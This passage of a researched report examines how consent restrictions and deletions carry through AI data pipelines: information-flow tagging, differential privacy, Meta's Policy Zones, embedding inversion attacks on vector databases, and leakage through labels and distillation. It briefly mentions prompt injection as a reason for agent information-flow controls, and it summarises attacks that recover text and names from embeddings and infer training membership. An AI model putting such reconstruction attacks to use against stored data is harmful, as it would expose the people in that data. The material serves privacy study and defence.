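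Replacing the original model would not repair the models built from it. The software firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected version, and the hotel chain would then have to repeat the merger. Corrections also carry a risk, because someone with access to both versions can compare them. Researchers have used such comparisons on simple models to reconstruct the data that the update was supposed to remove.

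A family tree of models would at least show which ones to check. The CNIL has built a tool called Genmod that traces the ancestors and descendants of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to the CNIL's *Open source AI project*, personal data in one model are likely to pass to models made from it, and to models made from those. In August 2026, the CNIL released a faster version of Genmod that updates its data every week from Hugging Face.

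The tool relies on what publishers disclose, and it shows only where personal data might be, not whether a particular model has retained them. In the February audit, 29.6 percent of models on Hugging Face declared a base model, about four times the share that declared training data. It is therefore easier to trace a model to its base model than to the people in its training data.

### The privacy cost of tracing

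Tracing derivatives can reduce privacy. To find everything made from Ana's chat, her company would have to keep records connecting her to each derivative, perhaps long after it had any other reason to know who wrote the chat. The GDPR's principle of data minimization limits personal data to what the controller's purposes require, so keeping a detailed history of each person's data can conflict with it.

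Provenance details can identify someone even without a name. Four records in CANDOR each describe only one speaker. Muller and colleagues concluded that the country, medical condition, recruiting institution, study protocol and agreement date would together identify such a speaker to anyone with access to the institution's patient list, so they keep most of these details out of the public description.

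Article 11 of the GDPR partly addresses the conflict. If a controller no longer needs to identify people for its purposes, it does not have to keep or collect extra information solely to comply with the regulation. If it can also show that it cannot identify the person making a request, rights such as access and erasure do not apply unless that person supplies enough information to be identified. The article only removes the obligation to keep the extra information, although Grasshoff and colleagues describe it as prohibiting controllers from doing so. They also warn that controllers could use a broad reading of the rules on identification as a loophole to avoid requests.

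The CNIL applies Article 11 to AI training data. Under its guidance, if data minimization requires an organization to blur the faces in an image dataset, it does not have to keep them visible just so that people can exercise their rights. It also does not have to keep identifiers solely so that people can withdraw consent, provided it told them this beforehand and they agreed on that basis. Developers must still document their sources well enough to show that they comply. The CNIL also recommends telling people what they could provide to help locate their data, such as a username, a picture or a web address.

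Under this approach, if the company had warned Marek that it would discard the codes linking customers to rows, it might lawfully answer his withdrawal by saying it could no longer find his chats in the training file. The company would have told him the truth, but his consent would be close to the kind that Nicosia thinks may be invalid because it can't be withdrawn.

Ana's refusal does not create the same conflict if the company checks her settings before it removes her customer number from the chat. The company can then leave the chat out of the training file, so there is nothing to trace.

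To act on Marek's withdrawal, the company needs some record of what came from his data, but that record could be fairly coarse, such as which month's chats went into which model. If Marek said when he had used the support chat, the company could work out which models to examine without storing a link from him to every row. The coarse record would not be enough to find his row, so the company could also give him a receipt with a random code when he consented and store the same code beside his chats, with no list connecting the code to his name. He could use the receipt to have the row deleted, but if he lost it, the company might have no way to find his data.

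## Can a data pipeline enforce a restriction on everything it computes?

A data pipeline can enforce a restriction on nearly everything it computes if every program in it copies the restriction from inputs to outputs and checks it before each use. The idea is fifty years old, and Meta runs a version of it across millions of datasets. The main difficulty is that restrictions accumulate. One refusal among thousands of chats restricts anything computed from the whole set, so a working system also needs rules for removing restrictions. Those rules limit how well the system protects people.

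### Denning's lattice and sticky policies

Ordinary access control determines who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. An employee who may read Ana's chat can paste it into a file that the training team may read. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, addressed this by giving every file, variable and user a security class. A flow relation, written →, specifies which classes may flow into which others. A combining operator, written ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. If a program computes *b* from *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the flow is secure only if their classes satisfy

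*a*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *a*ₙ → *b*

If the class of *b* is fixed, the system must block a flow that fails this test. If the class isn't fixed, the system can allow the flow and tighten the class of *b* to match. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, for example, a mixture of medical and financial information may flow only into places cleared for both.

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, security classes form a lattice. Any two classes then have a single least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both. The lattice structure also means that a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is, so a system can check one step at a time.

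In 2002, Günter Karjoth, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner of IBM proposed a similar approach to customers' consent, later known as "sticky policies". The policy a customer agreed to, and the choices they made, stay attached when the data move within or between companies. A later design, *Sticky Policies*, adds encryption. The recipient gets encrypted data with the policy attached and must request the key from a trust authority, which logs the request. But if the recipient decrypts the data and computes a score from them, the encryption does not attach the policy to the score.

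### The intersection rule

For consent, a policy tag can simply list the permitted purposes. An output then gets only the purposes that all its inputs share:

*P*(output) = *P*(input₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*(inputₙ)

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) limit the readers of derived data to those who may read every input. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read something derived from both. An output can similarly take the earliest expiry date among its inputs.

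Suppose Ana's broadband company tags its records like this:

| Item | Computed from | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's chat | | Support, service statistics |
| Marek's chat | | Support, service statistics, training |
| Ana's payment history | | Support, billing |
| Embedding of Ana's chat | Her chat | Support, service statistics |
| Ana's profile entry | Her chats and payment history | Support |
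| File of all chats | Ana's, Marek's and other customers' chats | Support, service statistics |

A training job could not open the file of all chats, because the file's tag does not include "training". The export program would no longer have to look up Ana's settings, because her refusal would already be attached to her transcript. The company also could not use her profile entry to target her with offers, because marketing was never a permitted purpose.

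This rule is cruder than the GDPR, which lets a controller judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Someone has to make that judgment beforehand and write the result into the tags. The tags also have to be updated when someone withdraws consent. If Marek withdraws his consent to training, the system must remove "training" from the tags on his chat and on everything computed from it, which it can do only if it has the provenance links.

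### Why tags pile up

If a fraction *p* of people refuse training, a blend of data from *n* randomly chosen people includes no refusers with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a refusal rate of 1 percent, that probability is about 37 percent for a blend of 100 people and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. For a file of 200,000 customers, it is effectively zero. Even if only one customer in 290,000 refused, the probability for that file would be about 50 percent.

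*Policy Zones*, a talk by a Meta engineer (Waye, 2025), identifies "label creep" as a practical challenge. If nothing counteracts it, nearly every dataset ends up with the strictest policy tag, and employees will probably look for ways around the system.

The simplest remedy is for the company to filter out refusers' chats before it blends any data. If 1 percent of the chats are theirs, it loses 2,000 of 200,000 rows and can train on the rest. The remaining customers may not be typical, though. If people who are tired of explaining the same fault refuse more often, the training data will include fewer chats like Ana's. Filtering also covers only refusals made before the data is blended, so after Marek withdraws, the company has to filter again and rebuild the file.

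The company could instead keep a separate data store for each combination of permissions. One yes-or-no choice requires two stores, but ten choices could require 1,024, many of them nearly empty. Meta (2024) found that physically separating data by purpose was costly and required frequent audits.

The remaining option is declassification, in which the company computes something from everyone's data and then deliberately removes the tag, claiming that the result does not reveal anything significant about any one person. That claim needs evidence, and the strongest available is differential privacy.

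### When differential privacy justifies removing a tag

A randomized computation *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The term ε limits how much adding or removing Ana's records can change the probability of any result. When δ is zero, her records can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely if ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1. The term δ is a small allowance, such as one in 100,000, for exceptions to this limit.

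Before publishing a monthly count of complaints, the company could add random noise scaled to the most one customer can change it. Ana complained three times in a month, so noise calculated for one complaint per customer would not protect her fully. If the company counts up to three complaints per customer and sets ε at 0.5, the usual method gives an average error of six. An error of that size hardly matters for a city with 4,000 complaints, but it makes the count useless for a street with five.

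The ε values also add up. Twelve monthly counts at 0.5 each have a combined ε of 6, which guarantees only that the year's results are at most about 400 times as likely with a customer's records as without them. The company therefore needs a limit on the total, called a privacy budget. *Solo* (2021) presents a tool that checks a program for too little noise and for errors in the total ε.

The comparison between *D* and *D′* resembles the EDPB's test for anonymity, but is quantitative. The guarantee is a good reason to remove a tag if it covers all of a person's records, the total ε is small, and nobody outside the system can see the result before noise is added. The same guarantee can apply to training labels and models.

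Declassification is poorly suited to Ana's refusal, however. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about her, but if the company trains a differentially private model on her chat, it has still done what she told it not to do. It should filter her chat out first. Declassification is better suited to restrictions meant to keep information confidential, and to results that the company computed lawfully before someone like Marek withdrew.

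### Policy Zones at Meta

In 2021, privacy engineers at Facebook, now Meta, wrote in an internal memo that they could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", according to Washington Examiner's *Leaked memo*. They compared the company's handling of data to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake and then trying to get it back, as quoted in VICE's *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to conclude from the memo that Facebook could not comply with privacy regulations, IAPP reported.

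Meta has since described Policy Zones, a system meant to enforce this kind of commitment. Engineers had previously relied on checks inside individual programs and access lists for individual datasets, but auditing these controls became unmanageable as the code changed. Meta illustrates the system with "banana data", which the company may use for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. An engineer tags the banana database. When a program reads from it, Policy Zones flags every attempt to write to an untagged destination. The engineer can then tag the destination, block the flow, or record that no banana data reach it. After resolving all the flagged writes, the engineer turns on enforcement, and any new write to an untagged destination fails.

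The version for Meta's data warehouse (Meta, July 2025) requires every output to be at least as restricted as its sources. Software parses each database query to find which tables it reads and writes, and a policy service checks the flow before the query can access the data. The system analyzes tens of millions of flows a day. Most tags describe a kind of data, such as messaging data, rather than one person's wishes. To apply individual choices, the system can require a program to run consent checks. Such a requirement would have stopped the export that ignored Ana's settings.

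For AI training, Policy Zones checks whole jobs. A job that trains a spam filter on messaging data takes on the messaging tag and passes it to the model and any intermediate files, although engineers can override inferred tags. Meta (2025) extended the description to generative AI in October, using its AI glasses as the example. The company traces data from the glasses through calls to language models and into training jobs, and starts a job only if the job's purpose is allowed for every dataset it uses. The tracing records link each trained model to its training datasets but do not show how much any one person's data influenced the model's parameters. Jha and Aydin's *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* describes tracing software that handles billions of links between datasets, programs and models.

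The first version of Policy Zones for the warehouse allowed elaborate rules, but engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked them. Meta switched to simple tags and handled the subtleties through declassification, which it calls reclassification. Depending on the tag, the grounds for this may include a differentially private transformation or a routine review by human experts, so much of the protection depends on those reviews. In some programs, it is unclear which outputs come from which inputs, so Meta still keeps the data in separate silos.

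All of this is Meta's own account, which gives impressive figures for scale but none for how many forbidden flows get through or how many reclassifications are mistaken. It is good evidence that a very large company has the resources to run such checks, but much weaker evidence that Meta can now make the promise its engineers could not make in 2021.

### Checking a program before it runs

*PrivGuard* (Wang, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes a research prototype that stores each person's encrypted data with that person's preferences, as its forerunner, *Data Capsule* (2019), did. An analyst submits a program together with a list of restrictions it is supposed to satisfy. PrivGuard loads only the data of people whose preferences are no stricter than that list, then examines the program's code to see which restrictions it satisfies. If any are unmet, PrivGuard locks the result and attaches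 a "residual policy" listing what is left to do.

In one example, an analyst calculates the age distribution of an app's users. The analyst excludes minors and hides zip codes but forgets to add noise, so the result stays locked until a second program adds the noise.

PrivGuard also catches what Denning called implicit flows. A program that returns 1 if a customer's name is Alice and 2 otherwise never outputs the name, but it reveals whether the customer is Alice. PrivGuard examines both branches of the program and applies the stricter outcome.

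Wang and colleagues tested the analyzer on 23 data-analysis programs. It took one to seven seconds per program, usually less than 1 percent of the running time for long jobs. The highest overhead was about 36 percent, for a program that ran for only 13 seconds. Handling the preferences of a million simulated users added less than 150 seconds.

Overhead is therefore not the main obstacle, but PrivGuard is weakest on the kind of restriction Ana chose because it cannot detect what a program is for. Analysts declare a purpose, and the system logs it for a later audit. An analyst who declared "customer care" could load Ana's chat and train a model on it. PrivGuard also treats training a model as removing identifying information, while the EDPB requires a case-by-case assessment of whether it does. Finally, PrivGuard collects preferences only once and has no provision for later withdrawal.

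### A pipeline designed for withdrawal

*Designing a dbt Pipeline for Consent Withdrawal* (Nordmann, 2026) describes a platform for analyzing students' data at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university. The university started from consent withdrawal when it designed the platform, which uses dbt, a tool that builds tables from other tables. The platform replaces students' identities with codes when data arrive. The data pass through two shared layers, raw and staging, and then split into two lanes. The pseudonymized lane keeps the codes, and the university deletes a student's data from it when the student withdraws consent. The anonymized lane holds results such as a course's completion rate, which remain after withdrawal. A small third lane records consent.

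The design depends on a rule that no table in the anonymized lane may read from the pseudonymized lane. Otherwise, deleting a student's rows could break the university's statistics or silently change them. An automated test looks for forbidden links and rejects any code that contains one.

All data leave the platform through a serving gateway, which checks consent on every request. It stops serving a student's pseudonymized data as soon as the student withdraws consent. A scheduled job called the "reaper" later deletes the student's rows and rebuilds the affected tables. Most intermediate steps are views, which keep no old copies because the database recomputes them each time they are read.

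The gateway and the reaper would work well for Marek's transcripts, embeddings and labels. The anonymized lane may not be anonymous, though, because the automated test checks where a table comes from but not how many people each row describes. A table with one row per student and no codes would pass, even though someone with access to the staging layer could match the rows by dates and grades. Nordmann doesn't mention a minimum group size or added noise.

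A completion rate for several hundred students would probably be anonymous. But suppose nine of twelve students complete a seminar, one student withdraws consent, and the rebuilt table shows eight of eleven. Anyone who saw both versions and knows who withdrew can tell that this student completed the seminar. A minimum group size of ten would not have prevented this, but adding suitable noise to the counts would have made the inference unreliable.

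The numbers change in this way only if the student's rows also disappear from the raw and staging layers, which feed both lanes. Nordmann says the reaper deletes rows from the pseudonymized lane but does not say what happens to them in the shared layers. If the university keeps the rows there, the student's pseudonymized data are still on the platform. If it deletes them, the next rebuild changes the statistics, which is the problem the forbidden dependency was supposed to solve. The university could avoid both problems by calculating each statistic once, with enough noise, and storing it permanently before deleting any rows, but it could not correct the statistics later.

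### Tagged text in a language model's context

Suppose an employee asks the company's AI assistant how to fix a recurring fault. The assistant finds ten old chats, one of them Ana's, and puts them in the language model's context, the text the model works from. The assistant then answers with three sentences about router settings. Ana allowed the company to use her chat for support, which covers this answer, but the company also wants to add the answer to a training file.

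With a database query, software can trace which columns an output came from. A language model can draw on its entire context for every word, and a chat can affect the answer without contributing any words to it. For example, the model might leave out one repair because Ana's chat mentions that it failed. The safe rule is therefore to tag the whole output with every restriction in the context, as Costa and colleagues do by default. This tag is the union of the input labels, which for restrictions is equivalent to intersecting the permitted purposes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) both describe more precise tracking as an open problem.

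Tags accumulate here as well. If 1 percent of customers refuse training, the chats of ten random customers have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one refusal, and the chats of 300 have about a 95 percent chance. An AI agent working through a long list of cases could easily read that many. Every later answer in the same conversation also inherits the tags. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's context quickly becomes too restricted for it to work freely.

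Researchers have mostly studied this kind of enforcement to stop leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Their methods could also be used for consent. One method is to keep tagged text out of the main model's context. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can have the text sent to a technician without reading it. If the task requires a fact from the text, a separate model reads it and replies in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The company can choose to let such a short reply through without the tag.

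On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that includes attacks, FIDES completed 16 percent more tasks with OpenAI's o1, and 8 percent more with GPT-4o, than a basic agent under the same kind of policy enforcement. Both models are now old, and the test measured security rather than consent. Even a yes-or-no reply can reveal a lot. The answer to "Is this customer angry?" is the same inference that the company stored in Ana's file. Twenty such answers are enough to single out one customer among a million, so the company would have to limit the number of answers.

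*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes tagging smaller parts of the context and using "soft" labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each input. This could work well for trade secrets, but someone would still have to decide how much of Ana's chat the company may use before her refusal applies.

Recent systems mostly keep the lattice and try to make it more practical. *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control to agents that persist between requests. It warns that richer rules can express more than a simple lattice, but depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. *Flowsh* (November 2026), a command-line environment for agents, also describes combining sets of authorized readers by intersection.

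Costa and colleagues describe a method from Siddiqui and colleagues that best fits Ana's refusal. It identifies which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If Ana's chat made little difference, the company can get an equally useful answer about router settings from the other nine chats and, if their tags permit it, add that answer to the training file. If her chat is essential, the answer keeps her tag, and the company can use it to help customers but not to train a model.

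## Can an embedding be traced, restricted and deleted?

A company can trace, restrict and delete the embedding of one customer's chat if it stores an identifier with the embedding. But many search indexes only hide a deleted embedding, and researchers have reconstructed text from the data left on disk. If an embedding is an average over several people, removing one person from it can reveal that person's data.

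### From chat to vector

Ana's company makes embeddings so that its AI assistant can look up old chats before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The DSK, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, explains the steps in its guidance, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). An embedding model turns each passage of a chat into a list of numbers, or vector, and a vector database stores the vectors. When an employee asks a question, the same model converts the question into a vector, and the database returns the passages with the closest vectors.

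OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a passage into 1,536 numbers, and nobody could tell from looking at them that Ana works from home. Many teams therefore assumed that embeddings keep a text's meaning but lose its wording, which would make them "privacy-preserving by construction", as Elaasar and Lopes (2026) put it in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* On that assumption, the company could delete Ana's transcript after ninety days and keep the embedding, or use an outside database service without sending it any text.

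### What researchers have recovered

In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered roughly which words a text contained, but not their order, and only from simple embedding models. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues exactly reconstructed 92 percent of Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from their embeddings. They also tested hospital notes of the same length, with invented names in place of the patients' real ones, and recovered 89 percent of full names but only 26 percent of the notes word for word.

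Short texts are much easier to recover exactly than long ones. Morris and colleagues tested an OpenAI model of the time and recovered 61 percent of texts exactly when the limit was 32 tokens, but only 8 percent when it was 128. They did not test longer passages. If the company embedded Ana's chat in long passages, the recovered text would probably be garbled, but it could still contain a correct name.

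These reconstructions required access to the embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) loosened that requirement by translating embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without needing any text embedded by both models. The method relies on the conjecture that models with similar training arrange meanings in similar ways. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a 2026 method that still has to query the embedding model but needs no training on leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Keeping the model's name secret is therefore weak protection.

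In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes reported results for two commercial models and an older open one, GTR-base. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, roughly the length of one short sentence in Ana's chat. The table shows how many texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
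| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health prompts may have been easier because many share stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", so the figure does not apply to medical records. The low figures for GTR-base are not reassuring, because Morris and colleagues obtained their 92 percent from the same model with a more thorough search and different texts. Elaasar and Lopes trained their software only once for each model and did not count recovered names, so their ranking of the models is tentative.

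### Defenses and their cost in search quality

The simplest defense is to add random noise to each embedding. In tests by Morris and colleagues, a little noise reduced search quality by about 2 percent and cut the reconstruction score to 13 percent of its original level. Ten times as much noise made search almost useless. However, the reconstruction software had not been trained on noisy embeddings, and might have done better if it had been. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) also concludes that search works only with minimal noise. Noise strong enough for a formal privacy guarantee reduces search quality far more. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues found that a search returned only 0.4 percent of the correct results under differential privacy at an ε of 10, which is still a weak guarantee.

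A newer defense, SPARSE, adjusts the noise it adds according to which concepts are sensitive. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that on one benchmark SPARSE cut leakage from 60 to 19 percent, while the usefulness score fell from 74 to 65 percent. That is a better trade-off than uniform noise gives, but someone has to decide in advance which concepts are sensitive. A broadband company, for example, might protect names and illnesses but overlook "works from home".

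Other defenses scramble the embeddings with a secret transformation that preserves the distances between them, so search still works. But anyone who finds the secret can undo the scrambling. When Chakraborttii and colleagues undid it, they could reconstruct text as well as before. *SHARD* (2026) notes that STEER, another recent defense, protects the question a user sends but not the stored documents. Until a better defense exists, the company should restrict access to its embeddings as strictly as access to the chats.

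### Face templates in Illinois

American courts have considered a similar question about faces. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a company needs a person's written authorization before it obtains a "biometric identifier", such as a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Photographs do not count as biometric identifiers. The act also covers information that is based on an identifier and used to identify someone. The company must publish a schedule for destroying these data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

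Derived data can fall under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act even when its source does not. In *Rivera v. Google, Inc.* (2017), Lindabeth Rivera alleged that Google had scanned about eleven photographs of her, taken by someone else, and made a template of her face to find other pictures of her. Google argued that because the act excludes photographs, it must also exclude information derived from them. The federal court in Illinois disagreed, reasoning that a face template is itself a scan of face geometry, however the company obtains it. The court added that without the act's rule on information based on identifiers, a company could arguably evade the act by converting an identifier into "a mathematical representation".

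The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it assumed the allegations were true. According to the National Law Review, it later dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not established standing, the right to sue in federal court.

Meta won a similar case on different facts. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's tagging feature converted each face into a string of numbers called a face signature, compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, and then immediately deleted it. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that BIPA protects people who don't use a service as well as those who do. But it held that the act covers only data that can identify someone, and that Zellmer's face signature could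 not.

The evidence for that finding came largely from a Facebook product manager, who stated that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature. Zellmer's evidence showed that a signature could predict age and gender, which was not enough to identify him.

Both courts asked whether the numbers could identify a person. Google had allegedly used templates to recognize the same face again, whereas Facebook had no template of Zellmer to match. The Ninth Circuit distinguished face signatures from the stored templates at issue in an earlier case against Facebook, so *Zellmer* does not give companies general permission to keep face embeddings. A company with labeled pictures can also identify a person from an embedding without reverse-engineering it. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared the embeddings of deleted photographs with those of labeled ones and picked the right person out of 158 in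 99 percent of cases.

*Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2024) notes that the Ninth Circuit is not normally the leading authority on an Illinois statute, so it is uncertain how much weight other courts will give *Zellmer*. BIPA would not cover Ana's written chats in any case, but if she lived in Illinois and phoned the company, an embedding of her voice might count as a voiceprint.

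### Text embeddings under the GDPR

Ana's embedding is personal data for her company because the company can link it to her, whether or not anyone can reconstruct the text. The reconstruction results matter more for a holder that has only the vectors. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymization (open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy, 2026), whether the vectors are anonymous for that holder depends on what it could realistically do. A firm that can recover names from the vectors would struggle to argue that its data is anonymous.

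According to the DSK, a company needs a legal basis for embedding personal data and storing the results in a vector database. It must also check whether embedding a text for semantic search and processing by a language model still serves the purpose for which it collected the text. People have rights of access, correction and erasure over any personal data in the database. The DSK assumes that the database holds the passages as well as the vectors, and does not settle the status of a vector on its own.

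The DSK recommends keeping data for different purposes apart and giving employees roles that limit what they can search. Ana's company could also store her policy tag with each of her vectors. A program looking for training examples would then skip those vectors, while a technician's search would still find them. A language model has no similar way to control which users can see which of the facts it has learned. The DSK also warns that a model may combine retrieved personal data with data from its own training, which could breach purpose limitation without any sign in the answer.

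### Deleting one embedding

If Ana asks for erasure, the company must first find her embeddings. That takes one query if each vector is stored with its transcript's identifier. Without the identifier, the company can embed the transcript again and look for a matching vector, as long as it still has the transcript and the same embedding model. It must delete the transcript along with the embeddings, or the next indexing job may recreate them.

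The DSK describes entries in a vector database as directly addressable and therefore easy to delete, which is true of the list of records but not always of the index used to search it. Many databases use a graph index such as HNSW, which links each vector to several of its neighbors. A search follows these links towards the closest match, so removing Ana's vector can break paths to other people's vectors. *DGAI* (2025) explains that repairs are slow because a typical index records which vectors Ana's vector points to but not which ones point to hers.

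HNSW indexes therefore usually mark a vector as deleted and leave it out of search results. A new vector may later take its place, according to *Curator* (2024). In the experiments in *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025), marking gave more accurate results than any other method tested, including regular rebuilding. But it freed no memory, and by the end each search needed about three times as many calculations as with the paper's proposed method.

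Chakraborttii and colleagues tested how much survives deletion. They put 5,000 Wikipedia embeddings into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500. ChromaDB no longer returned the 500, but its index file still contained all of them, practically unchanged. The HNSW index they tested from FAISS, a search library, has no working delete function. They could not read the file in a third system, Weaviate, but its database grew after the deletions, so they inferred that the vectors remained.

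The researchers then reconstructed text from deleted embeddings. They recovered 25.5 percent of the names in 98 biographies of living people, and 49.9 percent of patients' surnames in 1,000 artificial medical records. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until they adapted the software to medical text. The attack requires access to the database's files, which ordinary users don't have, though a dishonest administrator or someone who stole a backup might.

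Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that marking a vector as deleted may not satisfy the GDPR's right to erasure. They are probably right if the vector stays indefinitely, since storing it is still processing. A company that marks Ana's vector today and rebuilds the index within days has a much better case, because the GDPR only requires erasure "without undue delay".

| Method | Ana's vector in the current index | Effect on search | Earlier backups |
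|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as deleted | Remains until overwritten or rebuilt | Accurate, but slower over time | Keep the vector |
| Remove and repair links | Gone, if the software overwrites it | May become less accurate | Keep the vector |
| Rebuild the index | Gone | Good, but rebuilding is expensive | Keep the vector |
| Encrypt and destroy the key | Remains but is unreadable | Less accurate until someone removes it | Unreadable only if already encrypted with that key |

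Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting each customer's vectors with a separate key and erasing that key when the customer asks for deletion. This is fast, but they found that ordinary deletion can leave the key on disk. If the company uses another method, it also needs a list of past deletions so that restoring a backup doesn't bring back Ana's vectors.

Caches are easier to overlook. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes semantic caches, which store answers to past questions and reuse one when a new question's embedding is close enough to the old question's. If the assistant used Ana's chat to answer a question from Marek, the cache may keep the answer under Marek's question, with nothing to connect it to Ana. To find it, the company needs a record of which chats the assistant read for each answer. Without one, emptying the whole cache is safer.

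### Removing one person from an average

Companies also average embeddings, for example to represent a typical complaint and send similar chats to the right team. Suppose the average covers four customers' chats. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The mean *m* is (0.5, 0.2) and Ana's vector *x* is (0.9, 0.0). With *n* = 4, the mean without her is

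*m′* = (*n*·*m* − *x*) / (*n* − 1) = ((2.0, 0.8) − (0.9, 0.0)) / 3 ≈ (0.37, 0.27)

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if Ana's chat had never been included. But the company needs her vector for the subtraction, so it must update the mean before deleting the vector. Otherwise, it has to average the other three vectors again.

Anyone who knows both means and the number of chats can reverse the calculation:

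*x* = *n*·*m* − (*n* − 1)·*m′*

Even with the rounded figures, this gives (0.89, −0.01), very close to the vector the company deleted. Before Ana's request, a contractor who receives the updated mean each month had only the average of four people. The contractor could now recover her embedding, and perhaps part of her chat, even if the company never sent either.

Larger groups make a removed vector harder to recover if the company also rounds the means. For 200,000 chats, rounding to two decimal places could put each recovered number off by up to 2,000, when the true values lie between −1 and 1. Means stored at full precision give much less protection. The company could also remove several people at once, so that a comparison reveals only the sum of their vectors, but then Ana has to wait for others to request deletion. Differentially private noise would avoid that delay, but in a group of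 four it would also hide most of what the average was meant to show.

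## Do restrictions pass to labels, synthetic data and distilled models?

A restriction on Marek's chat normally covers a label attached to that chat. It usually doesn't cover labels that a model trained on his chat gives to other people's data, or a second model trained on those labels, because both may contain nothing about him. Synthetic data may or may not be covered, and recent tests have linked some supposedly anonymous records to real people.

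### Whose data is a label?

A training label is the answer a model should learn to give. According to the CNIL's *Annotating data* (2026), a label attached to personal data is often personal data too. The rights of access, rectification, erasure and objection then cover the label, and a company that erases a chat after a user withdraws consent must also erase the chat's label.

"Angry customer" is this kind of label, whether a reviewer or a classifier produced it. The CNIL might also object to the wording, because it asks developers to choose objective labels and avoid value judgments that could damage someone's reputation. "Third report of the same fault" would be safer. Ana's label also came from the quality team's routine work, and the CNIL suggests sorting or rewording such labels before using them for training.

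Customers supply other labels through their behavior. When Marek clicks "this didn't help" under a reply, the company can use the click as a label for that reply. The click is his personal data, and because he provided it, the right to portability covers it if the company relies on consent or a contract to process it.

Annotators also label material unrelated to any customer, for example by choosing the better of two replies to an invented question. That choice isn't Marek's personal data, though it may be the annotator's as long as the company can link it to them.

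| Label | Whose personal data | What to remove from training data when Marek withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| "Angry customer" on Marek's chat | Marek's, and sometimes the reviewer's | The chat and the label |
| Marek's click on "this didn't help" | Marek's | The click and the chat; an anonymous total can stay |
| An annotator's choice between two replies to an invented question | The annotator's, while linked | Nothing |
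| "Angry customer" on Ana's chat, from a model trained on Marek's | Ana's | Nothing, unless the label reveals something about Marek |

### When a model makes the labels

The last row of the table describes how a restriction can be lost even if no one breaks a rule about individual records. Suppose the company trains a classifier to recognize angry customers, using 200,000 chats, some from people who refused to let their chats be used for training. The classifier then labels 100,000 other chats, all from customers who agreed. The company deletes the original chats and trains a new support model on the labeled ones. An auditor who checks the labeled chats finds valid consent for every one, but the refusers' chats helped determine the labels. Distillation works the same way, except that a student model learns from a teacher model's answers instead of a classifier's labels.

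A pipeline that intersects permitted purposes would catch this only if it tagged the classifier as well as the data. The classifier and every label it produced would then inherit the refusals.

Some information about individual records can also pass to the student. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers as teachers on 30,000 pictures and had them label 14,725 different ones for the students. The researchers then tried to work out which pictures the teachers had trained on. For one photograph of a red parrot, they got the right answer 73 percent of the time using only predictions on ten other pictures, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only two of the ten showed birds, but the others had similar red hues, which the teacher had learned to associate with birds from the parrot photograph.

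In tests on small models, distillation made this attack less accurate on average, but it gave many pictures almost no protection. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a newer method in which a language model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's word-by-word predictions for them. The teacher may have private records to consult. Fresh answers from the student could reveal which records the teacher had used, even when a simpler test on fixed reference answers found little. A company that runs only the simpler test could therefore wrongly conclude that its distilled model is safe.

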